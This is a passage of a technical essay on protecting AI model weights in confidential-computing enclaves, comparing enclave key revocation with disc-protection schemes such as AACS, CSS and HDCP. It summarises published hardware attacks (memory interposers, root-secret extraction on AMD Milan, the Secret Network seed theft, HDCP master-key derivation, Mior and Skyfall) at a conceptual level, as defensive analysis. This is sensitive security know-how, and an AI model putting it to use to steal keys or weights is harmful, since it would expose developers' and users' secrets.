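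AMD replied in April 2026 that one of its experts did not believe any action was necessary, since the attack depends on a flaw already disclosed. AMD did not address the main consequence, which is that the attack reveals the root secret, and the 2021 remedy was safe only while that secret stayed hidden. Shen and Qin demonstrated this only on third-generation EPYC processors, known as Milan. Newer generations have an added check that blocks the first step, so a developer can protect its weights from this attack by refusing every Milan chip.

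### Revocation, resets and new hardware

When a version is unsafe, a verifier can refuse every machine that runs it. After a physical attack, the verifier has to identify the one processor whose key was stolen. Each Intel certificate and each AMD report contains an identifier unique to the processor, so the verifier can easily refuse a processor once it knows the key was stolen. Detecting the theft is hard because the processor keeps working normally and the forged reports look genuine. A developer may discover the theft only after the weights have leaked.

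Revocation through the manufacturer can also be slow, because someone has to report the compromise and the manufacturer then has to update its data. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that the organisation running the machines should be able to use its own list to withdraw approval of a machine immediately.

An Intel server can also receive a new identity through a factory reset. A customer on Intel's forum worried that an attacker might extract the key months or years before a data centre installs the processor, for example from a second-hand chip (Elod, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*). If the data centre resets the machine on arrival and vouches only for its new identity, a verifier that checks for this approval will reject reports made with the old key. A reset does not prevent a later theft. AMD's root secret stays in the fuses for the life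 of the chip, so the only remedy after a leak is to reject that chip permanently.

Replacing the hardware would be the thorough solution, but there is nothing better to buy. A server with a newer AMD processor avoids the Milan flaw, but the TEE.fail attack works on Zen 5. Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly all commercially available server enclaves, and Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that waiting for robust hardware fixes was "not realistic as of 2026". Intel's technical paper from April 2026 still describes AES-XTS as the encryption in all its server memory modes. Purpose-built tamper-resistant hardware is a different kind of product, and upgrading an existing server's processor does not add it.

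### Proof of location

Someone has to open the server to install an interposer, so developers can ask where the server is and who guards it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary attestation shows neither. According to the Ritual engineer's survey, Google publishes the firmware that its protected virtual machines use, so anyone can run it on a TDX server in a basement and produce an attestation that looks just like one from Google's cloud.

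Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, closes this gap with a second certificate. The organisation that runs a data centre records each processor's unique identifier and signs a certificate for it. A verifier first checks the normal attestation, then checks whether the organisation has certified the same identifier. An attacker can forge a report with a key from their own processor, but the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the processor's identifier, which the organisation has not certified. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests.

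Several other schemes do similar work:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, on behalf of a registered cloud provider | AMD | Meant for cloud providers only. On Milan, it relies on the chip key that Shen and Qin could forge |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel | No equivalent for other manufacturers' chips |
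| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | A prototype |
| Data Center Execution Assurance, by Rezabek and colleagues | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip (TPM) or a virtual version of it | Intel, in the prototype | Attacks on the TPM become a further risk |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Witnesses from several organisations, who inspect the machine | Intel and AMD | Inspecting every processor in person is slow |

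Adoption is uneven. When the Ritual engineer compared providers, Microsoft signed a statement that a protected virtual machine was running in its cloud. Google offered no such statement for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines, though work on one was reportedly under way. According to Sakurai, Intel has since released software for its scheme.

Blockchain networks had the most to lose from these attacks because they often let strangers join with only a valid attestation. WireTap demonstrated its attack against four of them. Every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had further controls on who could join or added them afterwards. A developer of expensive weights has even less reason than these networks to release keys to unknown machines.

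### When the operator is the party to keep out

After WireTap, Intel advised that "relying parties should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". Leaving physical security to the operator is reasonable when the operator is a large cloud provider with guards, cameras and strict control of who enters. Intel and AMD had also documented that they excluded physical attacks before these attacks appeared. But they have marketed enclaves as protection from the operator. In a 2016 paper, which Buhren and Krachenfels quote, AMD promised that even a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre could not access the data in a protected virtual machine.

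Rezabek and colleagues make the best case for trusting a cloud provider. They treat it as a disinterested third party because it would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own customers. This is plausible for the company as a whole, but an individual employee does not bear those losses, and the weights may be valuable enough to justify a large bribe. The employee would need about $1,000 of equipment, control of a server's operating system and a short time alone with the server. Good data centres make that difficult, but the developer is then relying on guards and staff vetting at least as much as on the processor. A government could also order the provider to cooperate secretly, and the provider's reputation would then offer little protection.

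Proof of location also does not stop remote attacks. An intruder with administrator rights over a Milan server could extract its root secret even if the server was in a locked cage, and its certificate of location would remain valid. Sakurai's design assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the organisation's machines, and it does not cover unknown software flaws.

The vendors' answer fails most clearly when the bank runs the model on its own servers. Under NVIDIA's trust model for such a deployment, the server operator should not see the weights. Here the operator is the bank, which controls the building, the servers and the staff who maintain them. A location certificate would confirm that the processor is at the bank, and a list of approved processors would include the one the bank's administrator had attacked.

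To keep the weights from a bank it distrusts, the developer would have to put the servers under somebody else's physical control. It could install them in a locked, monitored cage that the bank's staff cannot enter alone, or run the model in a third party's data centre and give the bank access over a network. Under either arrangement, the bank would lose much of what it wanted from running the model on its own premises.

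## Secrets that can be replaced and secrets that cannot

An attacker with an interposer can take a signing key from an Intel server, but Intel can make that key useless by getting verifiers to refuse it. The key is a replaceable secret because its value depends on other people continuing to accept it. Nobody can make the weights that the key unlocked useless in this way, because their value lies in the information itself. They are a non-replaceable secret, and the thief can still use them after new ones are issued.

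Whether a secret can be replaced depends on what a thief can still do with it after the owner has discovered the theft, issued a new secret and told everyone concerned.

| Stolen secret | What the owner regains by replacing it | What the thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Verifiers refuse the thief's new signatures | Keep whatever earlier forgeries obtained |
| Password | Control of the account | Keep what they read there, and try the password on other accounts |
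| Session key, which encrypts one conversation | Secrecy of later conversations | Decrypt any recording of the old conversation |
| Medical record | Nothing | Read it and publish it |
| Model weights | Nothing | Run, modify and copy the model |

The session key belongs partly to each category. Replacing it protects future messages, but anyone with the old key can still read a recording of the messages it encrypted. The same is true of the data key in the bank example.

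A thief needs a lot of computing power to use stolen weights, and the weights lose value as better models appear, whereas a diagnosis in a stolen medical record may stay sensitive for a lifetime. But neither the developer nor the patient can undo the theft by issuing a replacement.

### Forward secrecy and post-compromise security

Designers of messaging systems also have to plan for stolen keys, and they distinguish between protecting messages sent before a theft and protecting messages sent after it.

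Forward secrecy protects earlier messages. The IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, defines it in its description of MLS, a system for encrypted group chats. Even if an attacker has recorded all the encrypted traffic and then steals every key on a member's device, forward secrecy prevents the attacker from reading messages older than the oldest of those keys.

MLS achieves this with a one-way chain. After each message, the device computes a new secret from the current one,

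rₙ₊₁ = H(rₙ),

and deletes rₙ. A thief who takes rₙ₊₁ can compute the secrets that follow it in the chain but cannot work backwards to rₙ. Intel's version-dependent keys run in the opposite direction, so an attacker who breaks an updated processor may be able to open files sealed under earlier versions too.

Post-compromise security protects messages sent after a compromise. *On post-compromise security* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, 2016) gave the first formal definition. *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security* (Garratt, 2018) gives an informal version, in which a protocol has this property if Alice has a security guarantee about her communication with Bob "even if Bob's secrets have already been compromised". Garratt describes two situations in which this is possible. It sounds impossible because a thief with Bob's long-term key can do every calculation Bob can, and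 Alice cannot tell them apart.

In one case, the thief could use Bob's key for a while but never copied it. For example, Bob might keep the key in a hardware module that signs whatever it receives, and the thief might have had access to the module for an afternoon. Security returns once the thief loses access, provided that Alice starts each conversation with a fresh random number that Bob must sign. Otherwise, the thief could have the module sign a message in advance and use it to impersonate Bob months later.

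In the other, the thief has copied the key itself. Alice and Bob then need a second secret, which changes with every conversation and helps to produce the key for the next one. If the thief misses even one exchange, they lack information needed to compute the next key and are locked out. A protocol that carries nothing over from one conversation to the next cannot recover in this way.

TCB recovery similarly locks out the thief of an attestation key. It fails if the thief has the root secret, as Shen and Qin did on AMD's Milan chips, because the thief can then derive the replacement key too.

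Even a system with both properties can expose some messages. *How fast do you heal?*, by Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues, describes post-compromise security as limiting a breach to a certain number of messages, after which the channel heals. In the IETF's example, an attacker learns all of Alice's secrets, and Alice later updates her keys. The guarantees apply again to messages sent after the update, but the attacker may have read those sent between the compromise and the update.

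Forward secrecy and post-compromise security limit how many messages a stolen key can open, but they can't protect a message the attacker has already read. For a conversation, that limit is a great improvement. If two people write to each other for 100 days and an attacker has their keys from day 40 to day 43, the attacker reads four days of messages instead of 100. But if they send the same file every day, the attacker has it on day 40, and securing the other 96 days doesn't keep it secret. A developer that delivers a model to a customer's enclaves has the same problem, because each delivery contains the same weights.

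### The Secret Network's seed

The Secret Network, the blockchain whose master secret researchers extracted in 2022, had both replaceable and non-replaceable secrets. It runs smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer assets automatically, inside SGX enclaves on its members' machines to keep users' balances and transactions private. The master secret was a random 256-bit number called the consensus seed. Every member's enclave had a copy and used it to derive both the key that decrypted users' messages to the contracts and the key that encrypted the contracts' stored data. The seed had not changed since the network began, according to Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation*.

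Van Schaik and colleagues obtained the seed by joining the network. They bought a server with a vulnerable Xeon processor and followed the instructions for new members. The server passed attestation because Intel had not yet carried out its recovery. An existing member's enclave then sent the seed, encrypted for the new enclave, which sealed it in a file on the researchers' disk. The researchers made their enclave open the file, paused it partway through, and used the processor's flaw to read fragments of the encryption key and of the values the processor had computed from it. These values are partly redundant, so the fragments were enough to reconstruct the whole 16-byte key. The researchers used the key to decrypt the file and read the seed.

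Anyone can download the blockchain's encrypted transactions, so a person with the seed could decrypt every private transaction since the start and reconstruct users' balances and transfers. The researchers tested this only on their own transactions. The seed did not let anyone steal funds directly, because the network did not rely on enclaves to decide which transactions were valid.

The network stopped admitting new machines on October 4, 2022, and later moved to a new seed. The new seed protected later transactions from anyone who had only the old one, but it did not protect earlier transactions. Van Schaik and colleagues concluded that users should assume the privacy of all those earlier transactions was lost. Secret Network (2022) said seed rotation would limit any future compromise to "only historical data". That limit helps a network that produces new transactions every day, but a model's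 weights are all historical data once training ends.

The old seed also remained in use because the upgrade did not re-encrypt the network's existing data. Each new member's enclave received both seeds and used whichever one fitted the data, so an attacker who broke an enclave after the upgrade could still obtain the old seed. The network's developers were working on a way to re-encrypt the stored data, but that would not change the copies of the blockchain that other people already had.

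Secret Network and the researchers disagreed about whether anyone else had obtained the seed. The network said that only about 20 machines of the vulnerable type had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own. It could link nearly all the others to known members, and was confident that no data had leaked. The researchers say on their website, SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, that there is no way to know for certain. An attacker could have used a member's healthy machine to pass the seed to a vulnerable one that was never registered on the blockchain. Secret Network considered this possible in theory but not plausible. The researchers' position seems safer for anyone with something to lose, since the network's evidence covers only attackers who registered their vulnerable machines.

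SGX.Fail also divides the attack into two steps, and only the first had a deadline. Before October 4, an attacker had to join the network with a vulnerable machine and get the sealed file, which took no special skill. They could then break the seal at any time, even years later. Some ordinary members may have completed the first step unknowingly, just by running a vulnerable machine. Secret Network says it ejected the vulnerable machines and had their secrets deleted, but a disk backup made before the deletion would still contain the sealed file.

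In 2025, after the WireTap attack, Secret Network changed the seed again as a precaution and suspended the admission of new machines. It said the researchers had taken secrets only from its test network.

Van Schaik and colleagues advise developers to use several separate keys instead of one master key. If the Secret Network had used a different seed each month and deleted the old ones, a break would have exposed less of its history, although the enclaves would still have needed some way to read old balances. The advice helps much less with weights, because even if a developer encrypts each layer of a model with its own key, an enclave that runs the whole model needs every key.

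### Encrypted copies that the host keeps

In the bank example, the encrypted weights are on the bank's disks. Suppose the developer hears of a new flaw, re-encrypts the weights with a new data key, and sends the bank the new file. *Improving Speed and Security in Updatable Encryption Schemes*, by Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues, defines key rotation as re-encrypting the content under a fresh key and overwriting the old ciphertext. The developer can do the re-encryption itself, but has to trust the bank to overwrite the old file. If the bank keeps that file and later finds the old key, perhaps in a sealed file or a backup, it can decrypt the weights.

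Updatable encryption, the subject of Boneh and colleagues' paper, lets the host do the re-encryption. The owner sends a short update token, and the host uses it to convert the file from the old key to the new one without seeing the contents. Time is divided into epochs, each with its own key. *Interactivity in Constructive Cryptography* (2022) gives an exact rule for what a leak exposes. A database entry counts as compromised if the attacker gets an encrypted copy of it from any epoch outside an "insulated region". Roughly, an insulated region is a run of epochs whose keys have not leaked and which no leaked token connects to an epoch with a leaked key. The weights are a single entry that stays in the database the whole time, so an attacker can compromise them with the encrypted file from just one epoch outside an insulated region.

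*Revisiting Updatable Encryption* (2023) describes a danger in the tokens themselves: an attacker can save some encrypted files and all the tokens, wait for a single key to leak, then use the tokens to convert the old files to that key's epoch and open them. The paper proposes giving files an expiry epoch, after which tokens can no longer convert them. A key leaked from a later epoch then cannot open an expired file, but a key from before the expiry may still do so.

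A model developer can avoid tokens because it has the weights and can encrypt them from scratch. If it generates each key independently, later keys cannot decrypt earlier files.

| What the attacker has kept | What the attacker gets later | Can the attacker read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The old encrypted file | The old data key | Yes, even if the developer has since changed keys |
| The old encrypted file | Only a new, independent data key | No |
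| The old file and all later update tokens, with no expiry | The key for any later epoch | Yes |
| The old encrypted file | Nothing, because every copy of the old key is gone | No, unless someone breaks the encryption itself |
| The plaintext weights | Nothing | Yes |

Key rotation in cloud services often does less than this. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, warns that rotating a key in its key management service does not re-encrypt any data and "will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key". With envelope encryption, rotation changes only the outer key, which encrypts the data key. The data key and the two terabytes it protects do not change. According to AWS, the service also keeps every previous version of the outer key until the customer deletes the key altogether, so that old data remain readable. A developer worried about a stolen data key has to generate a new one and re-encrypt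 the weights with it.

It is hard to check that the bank has deleted the old file, because the bank can wipe one disk in front of the developer's inspector and keep a copy on another. The data on the wiped disk may also be recoverable with enough effort. NIST's draft *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) describes sanitization as making access to data on the media infeasible "for a given level of effort".

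Deleting the old key works better, because it makes every file encrypted with that key unreadable, including copies the developer does not know about. NIST calls this cryptographic erase. In the final version of its guidelines, released in September, NIST (2025) expands its advice on the method and explains when it may be acceptable with keys managed outside the storage device. The great advantage for the developer is that the bank does not have to cooperate in deleting the file. But the developer must remove the key from everywhere it has been, including its own key service, the backups and every enclave that received it.

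The bank's enclave is the most difficult of these places. The developer can limit its approval to a loading program that never seals the data key to disk and that wipes the key from memory after decrypting the weights. It can also have the enclave generate a new key pair for each delivery and destroy the private key right after. This gives the delivery forward secrecy, so somebody who records the message from the key service and breaks the enclave a year later cannot recover the data key from that message. The IETF warns that devices left offline for a long time may still hold old keys, and recommends evicting them from the group. Similarly, a server the bank has put in storage could still hold the data key if its enclave once sealed it to disk.

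These precautions protect the weights against later theft of the key. They do not help if an attacker has already copied the key, because the developer can delete only its own copies. An attacker may also be able to take the weights from the enclave's memory even after the developer deletes the key.

### Could weights be made replaceable?

The developer could train a new model and stop offering the old one. If the new model is better, the stolen one becomes less attractive, but it still works as well as before. A bank can make a credit card useless by cancelling it because shops check with the bank before accepting the card, but whoever has a stolen model can run it without anyone's approval.

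Researchers have tried to change this by training or modifying neural networks so that they work properly only with a secret key. In one design, the key determines how to shuffle the pixels of each image before it enters the network. Because the network was trained on shuffled images, it makes many more mistakes on ordinary ones. Another design uses a special chip that stores the key and flips the sign of certain calculations. A thief who copies the weights from such a chip but not the key has a model that performs badly.

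This is an advantage over ordinary encryption, because the weights can stay in their locked form while the model runs. But the key has to be on the same machine, or at least within its reach, and an attacker who can read the weights may be able to read the key as well. After that, replacing the key is useless. In the chip design, a simplified neuron calculates

y = f((−1)ᵏ w·x),

where x is the input, w is the neuron's weights, k is a key bit of 0 or 1, and f is a fixed function. A thief who knows k can calculate w′ = (−1)ᵏw once for every neuron and save the result. The new weights w′ give the same answers on any ordinary chip, with no key at all.

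A thief may not need the key, because much of what the network learned is still in the locked weights and further training can bring it out. Researchers have tested these locks mostly on small image classifiers, and for several of the locks, a small part of the original training data was enough to recover a good deal of the lost accuracy. It is unclear how well this attack would work on a large language model. Relying on the lock would be a considerable risk for a developer, since the thief can keep trying for as long as they have the file.

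Tying the weights to one chip has a similar weakness. The developer can encrypt them so that only that chip can decrypt them, which stops a thief from running the encrypted file elsewhere. But a thief who reads the decrypted weights from the chip's memory can run the model on other hardware, because the weights are ordinary numbers and running the model takes ordinary multiplication and addition. Revoking the original chip does not stop the thief from doing this.

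Revocation can work on a stolen model only if the thief still needs something that the developer can withhold. For example, the developer could keep some of the layers on its own servers, so that a thief who copies everything in the enclave gets only part of the model. The developer can then refuse to run the missing layers, although the thief may be able to train substitutes. The bank would also have to connect to the developer for every answer, which it may have wanted to avoid by running the model itself.

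Chip makers could also build every sufficiently powerful chip to run only models with a valid licence. They would have to do this worldwide, and older chips would still run the stolen weights. The film industry had more control over the machines that play its discs, and it could put new keys on each new disc.

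## What key revocation recovers in disc and film protection

Film studios sell encrypted films to people who own both the disc and the machine that plays it, and some of those people want to copy the film. A developer whose model runs on a bank's servers is in a similar position. The designers of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray discs, expected that somebody would eventually extract the keys from a player. When that happens, the industry makes later discs that the compromised player cannot decrypt.

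### How a new disc shuts out a player

AACS LA, the company that licenses the system, supplies 253 secret device keys for each player. Every disc has a key block, a set of encrypted numbers that are useless without device keys. According to AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), a player opens a film in four steps:

1. It uses its device keys and the disc's key block to calculate the media key, which is the same for every player in good standing.
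2. It combines the media key with the Volume ID, a number that the disc factory writes in a way home recorders cannot copy.
3. It uses the result to decrypt the title key.
4. It uses the title key to decrypt the film.

Only step 1 depends on which player is reading the disc. To revoke a player, AACS LA issues a new key block from which every other player can still calculate the media key. A disc can't check a player against a list, so the key block has to be built so that the revoked player's calculation fails.

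AACS LA (2019) describes a revocation scheme in which each player receives keys that belong to the other players, but not its own. Suppose players A and B sit on one branch of a tree, and players C and D on the other. Each player and each branch has a key named after it, which makes six keys: k_A, k_B, k_C, k_D, k_AB and k_CD. Player C receives k_A, k_B, k_D and k_AB, but not k_C or k_CD.

Suppose someone extracts player C's keys. AACS LA then encrypts the next disc's media key under k_C, which players A, B and D know but C does not. Those three players can open the disc, but player C and the person who copied its keys cannot.

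A player can calculate the keys lower in the tree from those above them, but not the other way round. Player A can therefore store k_CD and derive k_C and k_D from it. AACS LA can also shut out C and D together with a single key, by encrypting the media key under k_CD. C and D cannot derive k_CD, even if they pool their keys.

Shutting out both A and C is harder, because A has k_C and C has k_A. For such cases, each branch has another set of keys that only its members hold.

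| Players to shut out | Keys that encrypt the new media key | Players that can open the new disc |
|---|---|---|
| C | k_C | A, B and D |
| C and D | k_CD | A and B |
| A and C | One key that only B has, and one that only D has | B and D |

Each player in this example stores three keys, two from the main tree and one from its own branch. A real player receives 253 keys (1 + 2 + … + 22) because the real tree has 22 levels instead of two, which gives it room for about 4.2 million players. Revocation takes up little space on the disc. AACS LA puts the average at 1.28 encrypted entries per revoked player, and each entry has 16 bytes of key data, so a thousand scattered revocations would need about 20 kilobytes.

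The disc industry does use revocation. Van Schaik and colleagues compared the key blocks on published discs and found that AACS LA had revoked 45 software players between versions 61 and 70, and a single range of 1,000 between versions 70 and 72.

### CSS and HDCP

Revocation works only if the attacker still needs a key that the industry can refuse. Two other systems failed in ways that removed this need.

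DVDs use an older system called CSS. Each disc holds many copies of the key to its film, each encrypted under a different player key. If a player key was stolen, the industry could in principle have left the copy encrypted under it off new discs. But all the DVD players in the world shared at most a few hundred player keys, so dropping one would have hurt many honest customers. It would also have achieved little, because the encryption was so weak that an attacker could decrypt a disc without any player key, as Stevenson (1999) showed in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*.

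HDCP protects the video on its way from a player to a television. Each device has a public key v, a list of 40 bits of which exactly 20 are ones, and a private key u, a list of 40 large numbers. The licensing authority calculates the private key from the public one:

u = Sv (mod 2⁵⁶),

where S is a secret table of 40 by 40 numbers. Each 1 in v selects a column of S, and u is the sum of the selected columns. When two devices connect, they exchange public keys, and each combines the other's public key with its own private key. Both arrive at the same number, which they use to encrypt the video.

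This scheme is weak because it uses only addition. Anyone with 40 sufficiently different pairs of u and v can solve for S, just as two equations are enough to find two unknowns. In *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2001), Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues pointed this out and estimated that the calculation would take seconds on a desktop computer. An attacker could extract the pairs from 40 devices or buy them, since a manufacturer's licence offered 10,000 pairs for $16,000.

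HDCP has a revocation list, but anyone who knows the master secret S can make new keys that are not on it. There are about 138 billion possible public keys with 20 ones, so an attacker whose key is revoked can choose another. Crosby and colleagues also described a fake television that copies the player's public key and uses S to calculate the matching private key. To revoke the fake, the authority would have to revoke the honest player too.

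The warning seems to have had no effect on the film industry's plans, according to *HDCP Could Have Been Better*, a post from CITP, a research centre at Princeton. In September 2010, somebody posted S on the internet, and Intel, whose subsidiary licenses HDCP, confirmed that it was real. News reports called this a leak, but in *The master key* (2024), a talk at the German hacker conference 38C3, one of the people responsible said they had derived S from public sources and cheap hardware.

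After the HDCP master key leaked, an eavesdropper could calculate the key for any connection, and an unlicensed manufacturer could make devices that passed as licensed ones. CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* called HDCP "a dead letter" for security purposes, but expected little change for consumers because the big manufacturers would keep buying licences. Using the master key also required special hardware, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010), whereas anyone could copy DVDs with a program. The industry responded with a new version of HDCP that used standard encryption, which Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) describes as having all the qualities the earlier version lacked.

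The closest enclave equivalent to HDCP's master secret, S, is the root secret that Shen and Qin extracted from AMD's Milan chips, which also let them calculate keys the manufacturer had not yet issued. But that secret belongs to one chip, which a verifier can refuse. S covered every HDCP device, so the only option was to refuse the whole system.

### PowerDVD

One disc player, CyberLink's PowerDVD, relied directly on an enclave for disc protection. It was the only program licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC. Those discs use AACS2, a newer version of AACS, and PowerDVD kept the AACS2 keys in Intel's SGX. The program came without keys and had to request them from CyberLink's server, which checked the computer's attestation before sending them, much as the developer's key service does in the bank example.

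Van Schaik and colleagues found that the server also sent keys to computers whose attestation status was out of date. Most customers would never install a BIOS update just to watch a film, and CyberLink would have lost many of them by insisting on one.

The researchers extracted an unpatched PC's attestation key with the 2018 Foreshadow attack. They then ran CyberLink's key-download program outside any enclave and signed a forged attestation for it. The server accepted the attestation as genuine and sent the AACS2 keys. The researchers used these keys to play an unmodified disc in VLC, a free media player, on a Linux computer without SGX. They also outlined how to remove a film's encryption.

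Intel's part of the recovery had worked, since the attestation correctly showed that the machine was out of date, but CyberLink chose to accept it anyway. The researchers thought AACS2 itself was well designed and blamed its defeat on its reliance on SGX. On their website, SGX.Fail, they predicted that CyberLink would probably keep trusting unpatched machines.

They recommended that CyberLink divide its customers into small groups and give each group its own AACS keys, so that it could have a stolen key revoked without shutting all its other customers out of new films. They also recommended using the tracing built into AACS 2.1 to find out which group's key had leaked.

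Tracing is necessary because a careful pirate does not publish the device keys. AACS LA expected attackers to set up servers that give out title keys or whole films, to hide which player they had broken. Its answer is to put several slightly different versions of the content on the same disc. A player's keys determine which version it can decrypt, so a pirated copy helps identify the player it came from.

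With the four players from before, suppose A and B decrypt version 1 of a film while C and D decrypt version 2. On the next film, A and C get version 1, and B and D get version 2. If version 2 of both films appears online, D is the source, and AACS LA can revoke it. In this example, two films have to leak before the studio can identify the player. More versions per disc would narrow the search faster, but the industry would still need at least one pirated copy to examine.

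A model developer can probably learn more from CyberLink's decision than from the attack. The developer has far fewer customers than CyberLink, but each may pay a great deal. If a bank needs another month to install an update, the developer has to choose between cutting off an important client and leaving the weights on a machine with a known flaw.

### What stays open after revocation

People often say that a leaked key or film is "out there forever". For AACS this is partly true, depending on what leaked.

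| What leaked | Discs made before the revocation | Discs made after it |
|---|---|---|
| A player's device keys | The thief can open all of them | The thief can open none of them |
| One film's title key | The thief can open that film | The thief gains nothing on other films |
| A decrypted film | Anyone with a copy can watch it | Anyone with a copy can still watch it, but gains nothing on other films |

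A revoked device key cannot open discs with the new key block, but it still opens every disc with an older one, including those already in shops and homes, because nobody can change the key block on a pressed disc. The studio can reissue an old film with a new key block and a new title key, but a pirate can still buy the old disc second-hand.

The industry has one way to affect older discs. Each new disc also contains a list of discs that players should no longer accept, and a licensed player stores the newest list it has read. A player that has read a recent disc may therefore reject an older one. This is useful against illegal factories that sell counterfeits to ordinary customers, but it does not stop a pirate, whose own software can ignore the list.

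A decrypted film plays without AACS keys. Revoking the player that produced it stops that player from opening future films but has no effect on the copy. Revocation likewise has no effect on stolen weights, which is why they count as a non-replaceable secret. The data key for the weights is like a film's title key because each opens one particular work for as long as a copy of the encrypted file exists.

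### The darknet argument

One broken player might seem a small matter when millions of others still work properly. In 2002, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, explained why it is not. The four authors worked at Microsoft, and by "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share copies, from lending discs to file-sharing networks. They started from three assumptions:

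- Some of the people who receive any widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy.
- People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link these people to one another.

One extracted copy can therefore supply everybody. Even if the other players are perfectly secure, nobody has to break them, because their owners can download the film. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), a blog post on the paper, calls this "break once, infringe anywhere".

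Biddle and colleagues described a separate weakness, in which breaking one player shows everybody how to break the rest. CSS, the encryption used on DVDs, had this weakness, and code for decrypting the discs spread across websites and even appeared on T-shirts. Giving each player its own keys can avoid the problem, but it does not help with a film that has already leaked from one player.

The paper covers works sold to thousands or millions of anonymous buyers and expressly sets aside military and industrial secrets, so its first assumption may not apply to model weights. If five million people own a player and each has a one-in-a-million chance of extracting the film, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. If a developer sends its weights to ten sites and each has a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is just under 10%, assuming the leaks are independent. A leak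 is nearly certain for films because the audience is so large. A developer can keep the risk much lower by choosing few sites and guarding them well.

The rest of the argument applies better, with some differences. Two terabytes of weights would fill 20 of the largest Ultra HD discs, so the file is awkward to share. The paper made the same point about films in 2002, when most people had slow modems, and faster connections later removed that obstacle. Hardware is a more lasting limit. Any laptop can play a stolen film, but a model of this size needs about 25 H100s just to hold it in memory. Companies, governments and well-funded groups could therefore use a leaked frontier model directly long before everybody could.

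Slowing the spread of copies protects films better than it protects model weights, because a single thief of weights can do most of the damage. One person who secretly watches a stolen film costs the studio the price of a ticket. The harm comes from millions of people doing so, and anything that slows the spread of copies reduces it. Biddle and colleagues even thought that a weak protection system could be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model does not need to share it, so slowing its spread would not help.

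### Successive films and successive models

Revocation protects what the owner has not yet released, so it is most useful to an owner whose income depends on future releases. It suits film studios because their value is spread over many titles and they usually earn much of a film's income soon after its release.

Suppose a studio releases an equally valuable film every month, and each film earns half of its remaining income every month. On the day a new film comes out, it has all its income ahead of it, last month's film has half, the one before has a quarter, and so on, for a total of about two films' worth. If somebody breaks a player that day and the industry revokes it at once, piracy threatens at most that much income, and the next year's 12 films are safe from that player's keys. By contrast, a developer that releases one leading model a year and has its weights leak on launch day has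 lost control of its main product, and has nothing new to protect for another 12 months.

The studio would also keep some of the income that piracy threatens, because many people go on paying when a free copy exists. Although CSS was broken, DVDs sold "beyond the wildest expectations of the industry", according to Biddle and colleagues. They advised sellers to compete with pirates on convenience and price. A model developer can do this too, and many businesses would rather pay for a supported service than run stolen weights. But good service won't stop a thief who wants to remove the model's restrictions.

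Successive models resemble successive film titles, and the developer can encrypt each new model under a new data key and release that key only to repaired machines. Stealing the old weights through a flaw that is now closed gives the thief no access to the new ones. The developer also has an advantage over the studio, because a better model makes the old one less attractive, whereas an old film is as good as ever when a new one comes out. How much this reduces the harm of a theft depends on how quickly models lose their value.

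Revocation may protect future models less well than it protects future films, for two reasons. First, a thief can train a stolen model further or use its answers as training data for another, whereas a stolen film is no help in making its sequel. If the developer builds its next model from the old one, the thief has the same starting point. Second, a developer has to know about a break before it can protect the next model. Studios usually find out because pirated copies appear online, but a government that has stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet. Unless somebody else reports the flaw, the developer may deliver its next model to the same compromised machine.

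## How long leaked weights matter and how unlikely a leak must be

A developer that cannot recall leaked weights might judge enclaves by how rarely they break, and give vendors little credit for good repairs. The argument for doing so has five steps:

1. Enclaves will sometimes break.
2. One break can give an attacker a full copy of the weights.
3. No repair recalls the copy.
4. The copy matters for longer than the repair takes.
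5. The developer's assurance therefore has to rest on the chance of a first leak, not on the speed of recovery.

The first step is hard to dispute after 2026. In July, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) described a weakness in attested TLS, a protocol for connecting to an enclave over a network. An attacker can let a client check a genuine enclave and then make the client encrypt its data to a different machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The DDRop attack followed in September. An attacker who controls a server and has an interposer on its DDR5 memory can feed old encrypted data back to the processor. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attack works against Intel's TDX and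 server SGX and against AMD's SEV-SNP.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two more attacks on SEV-SNP, which followed in November. Mior interferes with AMD's security processor while the server starts, so part of the table that records who may access each page of memory stays blank. The hypervisor can then switch on debugging for a protected virtual machine and read or change its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers also copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation described the harmless software. Skyfall reads data that the processor leaves in its cache when a virtual machine fails to start. The team used it to recover a disk-encryption key.

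That key is an example of the second step, since an attacker who already has the encrypted weights needs only the data key to read them all. Both attacks require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the BIOS. These requirements would stop many outsiders, but not the administrators of a bank that runs its own servers. The third step holds because weights are a secret that cannot be replaced.

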